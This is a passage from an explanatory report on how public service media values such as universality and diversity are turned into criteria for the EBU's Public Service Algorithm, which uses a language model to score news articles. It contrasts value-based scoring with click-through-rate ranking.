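# Public Service Media Values as Criteria for Algorithmic News Selection

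## Public service news and how recommenders choose stories

Public service media (PSM) are broadcasters and online news services that have a legal duty to serve the whole public, usually with public money. Examples include the BBC in Britain, ARD in Germany and Swedish Radio. Together they publish thousands of news stories a day, more than anyone could look through, so like other large publishers they use software to help decide which stories appear and in what order. Such software often ranks stories by how likely people are to click on them. PSM have promised the public things that clicks do not measure, such as independence and a hearing for minorities, and some are now trying to build those promises into the software. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public service media in and around Europe, has built one such system, the Public Service Algorithm (PSA). It uses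 a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text) to rate news articles on editorial grounds.

### Public service media and their values

PSM differ from commercial media in their purpose and from state media in who controls them. A commercial publisher earns its money from advertising, subscriptions or both, so it loses money on a story that draws no readers. PSM may want readers just as much, but in *Empowering Society*, a declaration of October 2012, EBU members pledge to work for the common good "beyond the profit motive". A state broadcaster may also be publicly funded, but the government directs its coverage. The editors of a public service broadcaster are supposed to be free to challenge the government that set its budget.

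That freedom depends on arrangements outside the newsroom. The signatories of the declaration asked for robust legislation, adequate and sustainable funding, and professional governance to protect editorial independence. A government that can cut a broadcaster's budget every year, or replace its director, can pressure it without changing a script.

Membership of the EBU did not prove that a broadcaster followed the values that members adopted in the 2012 declaration. The list of members printed with the declaration includes Channel One Russia and the state broadcaster of Belarus, as well as commercial companies such as TF1 and Canal Plus in France.

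The EBU has its headquarters in Geneva and operates the Eurovision and Euroradio networks. By June 2026 it represented 113 broadcasters in more than 50 countries, according to 4RFV's *Moments Lab Partners with EBU to Accelerate Live News Distribution* (2026), a trade-press item. It is an alliance and has no regulator's powers over its members. When its General Assembly unanimously adopted six core values in 2012, the members were making a promise about themselves, and they undertook to monitor their own progress. These are the six, with what the members promised under each:

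- Universality: to reach every segment of society, with no one excluded, and to share a plurality of views so that citizens can form their own opinions.
- Independence: to make choices only in the interest of audiences, free of political, commercial and other influence.
- Excellence: to work with integrity and professionalism, to set a benchmark for quality in the industry, and to train staff.
- Diversity: to be plural in the genres they broadcast, the views they air and the people they employ, and to give voice to people with different backgrounds and histories.
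- Accountability: to publish editorial guidelines, explain decisions, correct mistakes, and report on policies, budgets and editorial choices.
- Innovation: to develop new formats, new technologies and new ways of connecting with audiences.

Most of this concerns how an organisation behaves over years. Nobody can tell from one article whether its publisher reports honestly on its budget or recruits widely. The declaration also contains no targets or measures, so anyone who wants software to apply the values has to supply their own. Accountability requires a broadcaster to explain its editorial choices, so if software makes some of those choices, the broadcaster has to be able to explain the software.

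The EBU's *Public Service Values, Editorial Principles and Guidelines* (2014), a booklet for journalists and editors, derives four more practical editorial principles from the six values. Journalists should be "impartial and independent", keeping clear of political and commercial interests and of ideologies. They should be "fair and respectful", which covers honesty about differing viewpoints and the treatment of sources, victims and suspects. To be "accurate and relevant", they must double-check facts and give enough background for audiences to understand a complex world. They should also be "connected and accountable", treating audience members as participants and letting them see how a media organisation works.

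A few of the EBU's detailed guidelines bear directly on the choice of stories. Editors should base their choices only on professional judgment and experience. They should not aim to please or displease any sector of the audience, and they should keep a sense of proportion about stories that may be mere hype. Under one guideline on impartiality, a broadcaster can achieve balance over a longer period, through programmes that complement each other, and need not include every relevant opinion in one item. An article that gives only one side of a dispute may therefore be entirely proper if others give the rest, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants to score articles individually.

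Ranking stories only by clicks would fit poorly with these guidelines. But the guidelines also give some reason to consider clicks, since a broadcaster that has promised to reach everyone has to care whether people open its stories.

### How a recommender works

A recommender is software that scores candidate items and decides which ones to show, and in what order. It works in three steps.

A recommender starts with a candidate pool, the set of items that could appear. For a news site, this might be everything published in the last day, except stories that an editor has withdrawn or that the site has no right to republish. The software gives each candidate a score that represents whatever the designers want more of, then sorts the candidates by score and fills the available places from the top. If there are 2,000 candidates and ten places on a front page, 1,990 stories are left out, and most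 visitors will never know they existed.

People can intervene at any of the three points by changing the rules for admission to the pool, altering what the score rewards, or overruling the finished list by pinning a story to the top. The admission rules are easy to overlook, but a good score cannot help a story that never enters the pool. For example, in the spring 2024 presentation *Innovation in Digital News*, EBU managers Jiménez and López Garrido estimated that only 2.3% of the stories that reached the EBU's news exchange had a chance of finding a new audience, and they attributed this to copyright.

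The most common raw material for the score is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times it was shown:

CTR = clicks ÷ showings

A headline that appears on readers' screens 1,000 times and draws 30 clicks has a click-through rate (CTR) of 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%. Another that appears 300 times and draws 12 clicks has a CTR of 4%, so it ranks higher by this measure, although fewer people have opened it. Dividing by the number of showings is meant to be fair to stories that have had less exposure, but the results are unstable when the numbers are small. One click in 20 showings gives a CTR of 5%, and one click more or fewer would make it 10% or zero. A story published a minute ago has no CTR yet. Click-based recommenders therefore usually predict a story's CTR from readers' past behaviour and the record of similar stories.

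Clicks are one form of engagement, a term for anything users do that a site can log, including reading time, shares and return visits.

Scores also differ in whether they depend on the reader. A personalised ranking uses a score s(u, i) for each pair of user u and item i. Someone who reads a lot about climate policy will see the new emissions story first, while a football follower may find it far down the page. In a single ranking for everybody, the score s(i) depends only on the item, so all readers see the same order, as on a newspaper's front page. With 2,000 stories and 100,000 readers, a single ranking needs 2,000 scores and a fully personalised one would need 200 million, so designers of personalised systems normally narrow the pool of stories first.

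Some arrangements fall in between. A site can show the same order to all readers in a country but vary it between countries, or it can choose stories to match the article a visitor has open. It can also let readers pick topics themselves. This is customisation, which differs from personalisation in the usual sense because the reader chooses knowingly and the software doesn't need to infer anything from past behaviour.

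Personalisation and click prediction are often used together, but neither requires the other. A "most read" list ranks by clicks and is the same for everybody. An editor could also limit the pool to stories with a high editorial score and have a personalised recommender order them for each reader.

### A European Perspective, YEP News and the Public Service Algorithm

The EBU's work on these questions grew out of A European Perspective (AEP), an exchange it launched on 1 July 2021 through which public broadcasters share and translate each other's online news. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025), the EBU engineers' account of the system, reports that senior editors from AEP newsrooms first drew up criteria for a public service algorithm in 2022. The EBU scheduled trial versions for April and May 2024. On 11 March 2025 it announced the launch of YEP News ("Your European Perspective"),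 a public website that draws on the same exchange.

AEP began with ten broadcasters. Advanced Television's *European PSB news-sharing initiative* (2021) lists them: RTBF in Belgium, Yle in Finland, France Télévisions, Bayerischer Rundfunk for ARD in Germany, RTÉ in Ireland, RAI in Italy, RTP in Portugal, RTVE in Spain, Switzerland's SWI swissinfo.ch, and the Franco-German channel ARTE. Each newsroom's online stories go into a shared hub, where software translates them. Editors elsewhere browse the hub, choose stories that might interest their own public, and publish them in their own language. The EBU's *Providing a European perspective* (2021) describes how these appear as a box of European stories on a broadcaster's home page or inside an article. PEACH, which the EBU (2025) describes as its platform for personalisation and recommendation, helps to place the stories. The EBU promises a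 label wherever software has done some or all of the selecting.

Republication can bring a story many more readers. Jiménez and López Garrido give two showcase examples. A Swedish Radio item from March 2024 had 440 views at home and gained 2,979 more through five other broadcasters, and an RTVE story from January 2024 roughly doubled its 4,057 views in the same way. The two managers' totals since July 2021 are 39,399 republications and a little over 12 million page views, or about 300 views per republication if all the views belong to republished stories.

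The pressure to automate comes from volume, since the exchange receives more stories each day than any editorial team could read. In spring 2024 it took in some 2,000 stories a day from 18 sources, and Mel and Noir give the same daily average a year later. Other EBU figures are higher. *YEP News* (2025), the press release for the launch, gives nearly 3,000, and Noir (2025), in *EBU Neo*, reports 3,000 new items a day in a store of over 3.9 million. The counts may not cover the same set of sources.

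The PSA is meant to make a first assessment of articles for editors. Swedish Radio, which already had a news algorithm, and France Télévisions started it together, with the stated aim of building the values of 2012 into an algorithm open to all EBU members. YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, an explanation for readers, describes the procedure. A language model scores every article in the hub from 0 to 5 on each of four criteria (in-depth analysis, diversity, cross-border relevance and forward-looking content). Editors can see which stories rank highly, check the reasons, and change scores they disagree with. An article's scores are the same for every reader.

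In the 2024 presentation, the algorithm's originators set out four stages of use. The editors of AEP would use it first, followed by newsrooms that want to check or improve their own stories. It would then serve as an example in discussions with policymakers, and finally members of the public would use it to filter news on any platform they liked. Mel and Noir's tests concern the first stage. In their design, editors use the scores as thresholds when selecting content for readers.

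The PSA is one of several influences on how YEP News selects and displays stories. The site offers stories in English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, and selecting one opens the original publisher's page with a translation laid over it. According to the site's editorial framework, stories appear by default in chronological order, grouped by theme. A story gets prominence when a person has verified the translation and judged that the story adds editorial value. Participating publishers can rearrange the display for readers in their own countries, and YEP News also plans to offer news feeds that readers can customise. Automatic selection may draw on a story's source, topic and format as well as its public service scores, and a separate algorithm looks for constructive journalism, which reports on possible solutions.

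Eleven organisations, including the Estonian broadcaster ERR, contributed to YEP News when it opened. (The EBU's page on AEP dates the opening to December 2024, three months before the press release; perhaps an early version went online then.) The news agency AFP has also joined. Newsrooms in the European Union that are certified under the Journalism Trust Initiative can now add their stories too, under an agreement between the initiative and the EBU. Reporters Without Borders set up this certification scheme with some 130 news organisations. The wider exchange has grown to 23 organisations in 17 countries.

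It is harder to judge how firmly all this is established. The European Union partly funded the project that produced YEP News and tested the PSA, and the EBU's *A European Perspective* (2024) gives the project's term as 1 June 2024 to 30 June 2025. AEP has continued beyond that term. Papadopoulos (2026), in *Strengthening European Public Service Media*, describes the exchange in the present tense as a working pan-European newsroom, though he is not a detached source, since he is president of the Greek broadcaster ERT and a member of the EBU's Executive Board. The PSA appears less established. YEP News' undated explanation says the algorithm preselects stories for the site as a test. The EBU's *Shaping AI in Public Service Media* (2026), which announced a session on AI in newsrooms held on 28 May 2026, still referred to introducing "the idea of" a Public Service Algorithm.

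## Decide what the score should reward: clicks or editorial values

Before anyone can build software to score news stories, someone has to decide what a high score means. A broadcaster can reward the stories people are most likely to open or the stories that best meet its editors' written standard. Either rule can sort 2,000 stories in seconds, but the two can produce very different front pages.

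A commercial publisher's choice of what to reward mostly follows from its business. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, compares the aims of private companies and public broadcasters in *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022). The report draws on interviews with 11 BBC staff and with people at six other European broadcasters. Private companies mainly use recommenders to increase engagement, time spent on a product and subscriber retention. The public broadcasters wanted to reach a wider range of people and be useful to all of them. Spotify and Netflix also publish statements of their values, but in the institute's view a company's values serve its business model, while a public broadcaster's values are its objective. Companies can measure revenue directly, but a public broadcaster has to find its own way to measure public value.

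The broadcasters found it hard to decide what the score should reward. Their aims were clearer for entertainment, where they could borrow methods from commercial streaming services, than for news. Some defaulted to click-through rate and viewing time. The institute cites the media scholar Karin van Es, who found that in 2017 the EBU and the Dutch broadcaster NPO were judging trial recommenders by the number of streams started and the average audience per minute, as a commercial service would.

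### How software learns to predict clicks

A click model is trained on a log of the stories a site has shown. Each entry records the user u, the item i and an outcome y, which is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. Most outcomes are 0. Upworthy, an American site known for its viral headlines, tested rival headlines on its visitors. *LOLA* (2024), a paper on automating such tests, counts 277 million showings and 3.7 million clicks in Upworthy's tests, or about one click for every 74 showings.

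In training, the model estimates for each entry the probability p that the user would click, and a penalty measures how far off the estimate was. A common choice is:

penalty = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Suppose the estimate was 8%. If the user did click, the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. If the user did not, it is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. The software changes the model's settings a little at a time to bring down the total penalty over the whole log. For any group of similar showings, the total is lowest when the estimate equals the share that really ended in a click. The site can then apply the model to today's stories and rank them for each user by

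s(u, i) = P(click | u, i)

which is the estimated probability that user u will click on item i if the site shows it.

Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe a working example in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*. They run POPROX, a research platform that sends subscribers a personalised newsletter of Associated Press stories. Their model, NRMS, gives an article a high score if it resembles what the reader opened before. It converts the words of a headline into lists of numbers and condenses these into a single list that represents the article. To represent a reader, it combines the lists of the articles they have clicked on. It then scores a new article by multiplying the reader's list and the article's list entry by entry and adding up the results. With lists of only two numbers, for a reader at (0.9, 0.1), a climate story at (0.8, 0.2) would score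 0.74 and a football story at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.18. Real lists are much longer, but the calculation is the same.

NRMS uses only an article's headline. Using the full text might improve its predictions, but the model would still be trained only to predict clicks. That objective has no term for importance or accuracy. A change in pension law and a tour of a celebrity's kitchen get the same score if equally many people would open them, and a false headline that draws a click is recorded as a success. The click log also doesn't record whom a story leaves out. Because a click comes before the reading, it can't show what the reader learned. Someone who gets the essential news from a well-written headline and doesn't click is recorded as a 0.

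Placement distorts the log as well. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed that recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky, reports that a post's position strongly affects how often people like or repost it. If news readers behave similarly, a story that an editor put at the top of the page will look more attractive in the log than it was. Engineers can partly correct for this, for instance by shuffling some stories' positions on the page, but if the site never showed a story to anyone, the log contains no responses to correct.

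### Scoring the text instead

A value score v(i), such as the PSA's, depends only on the article's text, so the broadcaster can compute it without browsing histories or a sign-in, moments after a story arrives. A ranking based on such scores also gives readers a shared selection of news. The Ada Lovelace Institute worries that people who see different selections will know less about what others have seen and find it harder to discuss the news with them.

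But a value score also has gaps. It doesn't measure whether anybody wants to read the story. None of the PSA's four criteria covers factual accuracy, so the system has to rely on the newsrooms that supply the articles to get the facts right. A rating of the text can establish what readers could have learned from it, but not what they did learn. Mel and Noir criticise existing systems for putting CTR ahead of public service values, but they leave to future research how audiences respond to the stories that the PSA rates highly.

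A small example shows how the two scores can conflict. Suppose a site has three articles. A is about a film star's divorce, B analyses why rural hospitals are closing in several countries, and C reports how one city is coping with a heatwave. Each can earn up to 20 value points, five for each PSA criterion. (Adding up the criteria with equal weight is only one way to use them.)

| Article | Click probability | Value points (out of 20) | Place by clicks | Place by value |
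|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3% | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 5% | 9 | 2 | 2 |

Ranking by clicks gives the order A, C, B, and ranking by value reverses it to B, C, A. If the site has 10,000 visitors and room for one story, it can expect 800 clicks from A, 500 from C or 300 from B. An editor who leads with B instead of A gives up 500 clicks, while one who leads with A gives up 300 readings of the hospital story, a loss that a CTR report would not show. A site can also blend the two scores, and some blends would put C first.

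The example is designed so that the two rankings are exact opposites. If the stories people click on were usually also the valuable ones, a broadcaster could rank by clicks without defining its values.

### What engagement ranking favours

Some evidence suggests that rewarding clicks produces different results from rewarding editorial values, though most of it concerns social media feeds or headlines rather than a public broadcaster's choice of stories.

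Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. The participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and interact with them as they normally would. Then they divided ten coins among eight other posts from the same categories, according to how much of that kind of material they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their behaviour in the first task showed no such preference. The study can't establish how common this gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded the four people who did not show it.

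The second part of the study is more informative. In interviews, participants chose and ranked posts from a set of 15 for a fictional young user. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random selections did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). They put more trustworthy sources near the top and offered a similar mix of left-wing and right-wing views. But the engagement feed was crude and did not adapt to the user. The participants had also just discussed which values an ideal feed should serve, which probably encouraged them to choose worthier posts than they normally would.

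*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a milder conflict. Participants chose the values they wanted to see more of, and software re-ranked their feeds accordingly. The new order did not correlate with the engagement order. In the original feeds, values with a personal focus scored higher on average (4.14) than values with a social focus (1.55), though both varied widely.

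A lack of correlation between clicks and editorial value would be a problem for a broadcaster, though a negative correlation would be worse. If the two were unrelated, the best hospital story of the day would be no more likely than any other story to reach a front page ranked by clicks. With 2,000 candidates and ten places, its chance would be one in 200.

Experiments with headlines give larger numbers and firmer evidence of cause and effect. Upworthy showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story, so differences in CTR should come from the wording and not the subject. The Upworthy Research Archive gives researchers access to the results of tests from early 2013 to April 2015. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 of these headlines, which had been shown 164 million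 times. Headlines that combined negative language with references to group identity raised CTR by 9.9%.

The best-known analysis of the archive is by Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. They examined 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines, using a dictionary to count positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the CTR by 2.3% and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average CTR was 1.39%, so one more negative word would bring it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks in 10,000 showings. (Some 99% of the headlines had a CTR below 6%, so article A in the example above would have been a rare hit.)

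An effect of that size hardly matters for a single headline, but it can matter in a ranking, where the story with a slightly higher score gets the slot and the other gets nothing. Upworthy's writers could also change much more than one word. In one test that Robertson and colleagues reproduce, two headlines for the same story had CTRs of 0.92% and 0.21%.

The finding about negative words held in two checks. Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, reported that 22% of the tests may not have assigned visitors at random, probably because of a fault in how Upworthy's site cached pages between June 2013 and January 2014. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. In *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025) used two language models instead of the dictionary to judge each headline's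 tone. They still found the effect of negativity, but no sign that a positive tone reduces clicks.

The implications for choosing stories are less clear. Each test compared ways of presenting a single story, on an American site that specialised in viral content more than ten years ago. Negative news is also often important. An investigation into avoidable deaths at a hospital would have a grim headline and might deserve full marks for depth. The experiments show that wording unrelated to a story's importance affects clicks, but not that the most-clicked stories are the worst.

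In 2018 the BBC's Datalab team began building a recommender that suggests further articles to someone reading a news article. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the team's early measures included whether a list of suggestions contained an article that the user actually opened within 30 minutes. Some prototypes did better on certain measures, but the editors still disliked them. The team then asked the editors to grade whole lists of suggestions, and agreed with them on a target of no "unacceptable" lists and at most 10% "inappropriate" ones. This case comes from one newsroom, and the measures covered diversity and novelty as well as clicks, but it concerns public service news and the people whose judgment a value score is supposed to capture.

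### What clicks are good for

Clicks give editors information they would otherwise lack. If thousands of people ignore a story about a new tax rule, perhaps they don't need it, or perhaps the headline doesn't make clear that the rule affects them. In either case, the newsroom ought to know that readers are skipping the story. Clicks also show differences between readers that a single value score cannot capture. For example, a farmer and a nurse may both be well served by the news and still want different parts of it.

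Clicks are also easy to obtain because sites already collect them. Kim and colleagues note that platforms like such data because it requires neither questions to users nor decisions by editors. Research reinforces this reliance on clicks. Higley and colleagues wanted their newsletter to take account of the topics readers said they cared about, but they could not find a single paper on news recommendation that used declared interests in this way. The public datasets on which researchers train their models contain clicks but not declared interests.

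For a public broadcaster, the strongest argument for rewarding clicks is universality, since people don't benefit from a valuable story they never open. Koen Muylaert of the Flemish broadcaster VRT told the Ada Lovelace Institute that "you can only inspire people if they intensively use your products". NPO found in experiments that when it gave public value too much weight, a much smaller share of people watched what it recommended, so it settled on a low weight.

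A click-based recommender can also serve public interest journalism by finding readers for it. Laura Gartry, a producer at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, makes this point in *Personalised news*, based on interviews with publishers in five countries. Much of what a news organisation produces never finds an audience, and software can match a specialised report with the few thousand people who would want it. At Canada's *Globe and Mail*, algorithms run almost the whole homepage, but editors always choose the top three stories.

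Comparing the PSA only with the crudest commercial practice would also be unfair, because many commercial systems now use richer signals than CTR. Subscription services want customers to renew, and a headline that attracts clicks but disappoints readers may cost them money later. A system that rewards reading time or return visits will penalise some of the clickbait that a pure CTR ranking would promote. Article B might well overtake article A if the few people who opened it stayed for ten minutes. But these signals still measure behaviour. Readers may spend a long time on a story because it is illuminating or only because it is long, and they may keep returning to a site that never reports on people unlike themselves.

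### Should editors override what people choose?

A broadcaster looks paternalistic if it puts the hospital story first when it knows that more than twice as many visitors would rather open the divorce story. The visitors are adults, they probably pay for the service through a fee or taxes, and they haven't agreed to let an editor decide what is good for them.

When the BBC introduced the Light Programme in 1945 as a more entertaining alternative to the serious Home Service, it raised the question of whether public broadcasting should give people what they want or what they need. Automation makes the problem somewhat worse. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that differences between individual editors used to even out over many decisions, whereas software applies the same interpretation of the organisation's values every time. Critics already accuse public broadcasters of being unrepresentative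 of their audiences. If the people who write the criteria share a blind spot, the software will repeat it every time it scores a story.

One reply from defenders of value scores is that people click out of curiosity, habit or irritation, and often wish afterwards that they hadn't, so a click is not a considered preference. A participant in the study by Kim and colleagues had once liked a post about a conspiracy theory and then received many similar posts. The software selected them based on the participant's behaviour, without accounting for what the participant wanted to see.

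This is a good argument against treating clicks as votes, but it does not show that editors should decide. If clicks misrepresent what people want, the natural remedy is to ask them. POPROX does so by letting subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale. But people may give answers they think reflect well on them, and even sincere answers are hard to turn into a ranking. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed users about what they wanted in a feed. The users approved the resulting lists of preferences but did not prefer the feeds built from them. One reason was that the interviews recorded what people wanted but not what mattered most to them, and the researchers have since added a step in which users set priorities. Editors who agree on four criteria could have the same problem when deciding how much each one counts.

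Every ranking reflects somebody's choice, so editors who intervene are not disturbing a natural order of the news. Chronological order favours newsrooms that publish often, and ranking by clicks favours stories with an immediate appeal. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls choosing a measure a political act, because it gives power to whoever makes the choice. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told Gartry that a platform that targets only click-through rate will probably drop public interest stories in favour of more popular ones, and that its designers need to think harder about the goal.

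A click ranking is therefore not neutral, and anyone who uses one has to defend it as a choice. Still, it gives readers more influence than a value ranking does, because it changes with their behaviour, while a value ranking changes only when editors revise the criteria.

The strongest argument for PSM is that they have a mandate, unlike a bookshop, which may stock whatever sells. *Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025) reports that VRT's contract with the Flemish government requires it to develop a recommender that broadens people's tastes. A market research adviser at VRT told the researchers that a commercial organisation would have it "much easier" because it could give viewers more of the same. An elected government has asked VRT for something other than the most clickable selection, so the broadcaster is not just imposing its own preferences. Not every broadcaster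 has such explicit instructions. Iordache and colleagues found no requirements about algorithms in British policy, and the BBC has set its own aims for them.

Such a mandate justifies some departure from clicks, but not every departure editors might want. It obliges a broadcaster to offer depth and give minorities a hearing, and equally to reach people who have little patience for long analyses. Readers' freedom to look elsewhere on the site does little to resolve this, because an article's position strongly affects whether they notice it.

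How a broadcaster steers its readers therefore matters too. *Balancing Personalization and Public Values* (Finarelli, Rochel and colleagues, 2025) suggests three conditions for doing so legitimately: the recommendations should match the broadcaster's public duties, the guidance should be ethical, and the public should take part in the design to limit wider risks. Working with the Swiss broadcaster RTS, the researchers also propose modelling why people come to the news, for example to fill a gap in their knowledge, and relying less on how they click. Publishing the criteria would help outsiders challenge them, though most readers may not be very interested. NPO told the Ada Lovelace Institute that in its own research many users did not care why they received a particular recommendation.

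The public can also help decide what counts as valuable. NPO takes its public value scores from a panel of 1,500 experts and ordinary citizens, who rate each programme on its on-demand service from 1 to 100.

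## Turn broad values into a short list of criteria

A broadcaster that decides to reward its values must first restate them as criteria, qualities that a rater, human or software, can look for in a single story. A word like "excellence" is too broad to score. YEP News gives this restatement as one of the PSA's purposes, because newsrooms in different countries find it hard to apply an idea as broad as "diversity" consistently. The choice of criteria matters at least as much as the choice of software, since a value left out at this stage has no influence on the scores.

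### From six values to four criteria

The PSA's four criteria do not correspond one to one with the EBU's six values. Mel and Noir report that the steering committee, mostly senior editors, started from European public service values and gradually adapted the criteria to the aims of AEP. They don't say which value led to which criterion, but the EBU's documents share enough wording to allow a reconstruction.

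| Criterion | The committee's short definition | Closest declared source |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | Stories that use expert, fact-based analysis to orientate audiences about important issues or events | The editorial principle "accurate and relevant" (2014) |
| Diversity | "Stories about under-reported communities that add new voices and perspectives" | The value of diversity (2012), by way of AEP's own principles |
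| Cross-border relevance | Stories with a universal side that would mean something to people across Europe | AEP's own principles |
| Forward-looking content | "Stories showcasing innovative, forward-looking and constructive approaches to universal problems" | AEP's interest in how other countries handle shared problems |

Diversity is the criterion that can be traced most clearly to the 2012 declaration, in which EBU members promise to give voice to people with different backgrounds, histories and stories. The EBU later drew up editorial principles for AEP, which it says are anchored in the six values. One principle is to include "voices, views, and personal testimonies from across Europe's social landscape", and the PSA's guide for editors repeats the phrase. But this criterion is narrower than the value in the declaration, which also covers the range of genres, the people a broadcaster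 employs and the airing of competing views. An interview with a Sami reindeer herder fits the PSA's criterion well, but a fair debate between two economists about interest rates does not, even though the members promised that kind of plurality too.

Excellence is the value most obviously related to in-depth analysis, but under that heading the members promise integrity, high standards and trained staff without mentioning analysis. The EBU's 2014 booklet comes closer, with a commitment to provide context and background that help audiences understand a complex world. The PSA's guide for editors adds a preference for stories that analyse the day's leading news, and warns against treating length as a sign of depth.

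Cross-border relevance comes from the purpose of the exchange rather than from universality, since a story that interests only its home audience is of no use to newsrooms elsewhere. The criterion's definition includes the word "universal", but the meaning has changed. In the declaration, universality means reaching everybody, while the PSA's raters consider whether a topic matters across Europe. A flood warning that reaches every household in one valley serves universality but has little cross-border relevance. AEP's principles include covering themes that matter to all Europeans and reporting on how the decisions of European institutions affect citizens, and both appear in the PSA's guide.

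The link between forward-looking content and the value of innovation is weaker still. When broadcasters commit to innovation, they promise new formats and technologies of their own, whereas the criterion concerns new ideas that other people are trying out. A plainly written report on a cheaper way to insulate old flats could score highly where a technically impressive account of a war might get nothing. YEP News' *Aggregator Editorial Framework* (2024) comes closer to this criterion with its aim of showing how key challenges are "addressed and overcome in comparable environments".

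The guide for editors also justifies this criterion on the grounds that stories about ways to improve everyday life can help counter news avoidance. In the EBU's *From Covid-19 to Europe at war* (2023), the algorithm was still expected to find content that "strongly engages audiences". So the people behind the PSA never entirely gave up on engagement, even though they left clicks out of the score.

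Two of the four criteria therefore come more from the exchange than from the 2012 values. That is reasonable for a tool that serves the exchange, but it matters to any broadcaster that borrows the list for its own site. If a regional station mainly covers local councils and courts, many of its most useful stories would score low on cross-border relevance.

### Values without a criterion

Independence and accountability have no criterion because they describe the publisher, and an article does not show whether a minister's office called the newsroom. AEP therefore addresses these values when it admits a source. Participating organisations agree to put their content through independent and accountable editorial processes and to handle complaints and corrections systematically. For the public site, YEP News binds them to terms of reference that include a policy on corrections and withdrawals,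 and the EBU has a procedure for formal complaints. Newsrooms that enter through the Journalism Trust Initiative must first have an independent third party certify their editorial processes, transparency and ethics policies.

However, admission is a yes-or-no decision about a newsroom, so every story from an admitted newsroom is trusted equally. If a government replaces a broadcaster's director and coverage of ministers becomes timid, the stories may still receive top scores for depth and cross-border relevance until someone reconsiders the broadcaster's membership in the exchange. Certification has a similar limit, because good procedures make honest reporting more likely but don't guarantee it in a particular article.

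Universality describes the service as a whole. No single story reaches everyone, and a broadcaster can only find out whom it misses by looking at its whole audience. The EBU's *Peer to peer review on PSM values* describes one way to assess such a value. A broadcaster writes a self-assessment, and then managers and professionals from other EBU members visit. They assess universality by reach, accessibility and social cohesion, and accountability by transparency, reporting and self-regulation.

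Some qualities of a whole service can be counted. The EBU (2023) suggests that national regulators deciding which services deserve a prominent place on television menus might consider how much time a service gives to news and current affairs, or what proportion of its programmes are accessible. The list in *Fast Forward* (2024), from the Austrian broadcaster ORF, is longer than the EBU's, with 18 categories in five groups. It puts transparency, innovation and competence under "corporate value", separate from what programmes do for individuals and society.

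The PSA also leaves out some values that raters could easily identify in a text. YEP News wants stories that explore Europe's cultures, languages and traditions, but no criterion is devoted to them. Nor is there one for journalism that holds the powerful to account, although members describe themselves in the 2012 declaration as "free to challenge the powerful". An investigation that exposes a bribery scheme may score well on depth, but it will score poorly on looking forward unless the reporter also found somebody with a remedy. The committee had to leave good things out to keep the list short enough for a busy newsroom, but it could have chosen different ones to omit.

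### What a text can show

One way to sort values is to ask whether two careful readers could settle a disagreement about each one using only the article. They could settle whether the story quotes a member of a minority, but not whether the reporter had been free to drop the story.

Many qualities cannot be judged from the article alone. Readers need outside evidence to judge whether a claim is true, and they need to know what other newsrooms have published to judge whether a story is original or a community is under-reported. Importance also changes with the day. An explanation of how a caretaker government works is usually background, but it becomes essential the morning after a cabinet falls. A system that scores each article alone has to leave these qualities out or let the rater rely on general knowledge that may be out of date.

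This sorting is necessary, but it can lead designers to treat what they can measure as all that they value. This has already happened to some extent in news recommendation research. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) looked at 171 papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender. Of these, 98 used the same dataset, MIND, which Microsoft compiled from its news site. MIND records which articles people clicked and which they saw but ignored, along with each article's title and category, but it has no information about the viewpoints in an article. Only about 30% of its articles are news, and the rest cover topics like food, sport and lifestyle.

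Researchers can use such data to predict clicks, but they can hardly use it to develop a recommender that offers readers a range of opinions. Software for detecting viewpoints is not ready to use off the shelf, and paying people to label articles by hand is slow and expensive. Competitions also encourage researchers to focus on predicting clicks. The organisers of a 2024 contest based on Danish news data invited entrants to consider normative aims too, but ranked them on how well they predicted clicks. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek report that all the entrants pursued accuracy alone.

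Language models make more qualities easy to measure, which is why the PSA can have a criterion like in-depth analysis, but it is still tempting to favor whatever is easiest to measure. The committee kept its definitions short because experienced editors could apply them with their own judgment. Mel and Noir had to give the models longer and more explicit instructions, and they regard translating the definitions into such instructions as an unsolved problem. The visible marks of a quality, such as a named expert, are much easier to spell out than the quality itself. The PSA's points rules rely on such marks, even though an article can quote a professor and explain nothing.

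A broadcaster can limit the damage by recording the values it could not turn into criteria and checking each one another way, as AEP does for independence. Otherwise people will gradually treat the four scores as a measure of public service as a whole, simply because those are the numbers they see on the screen.

### Other ways to choose

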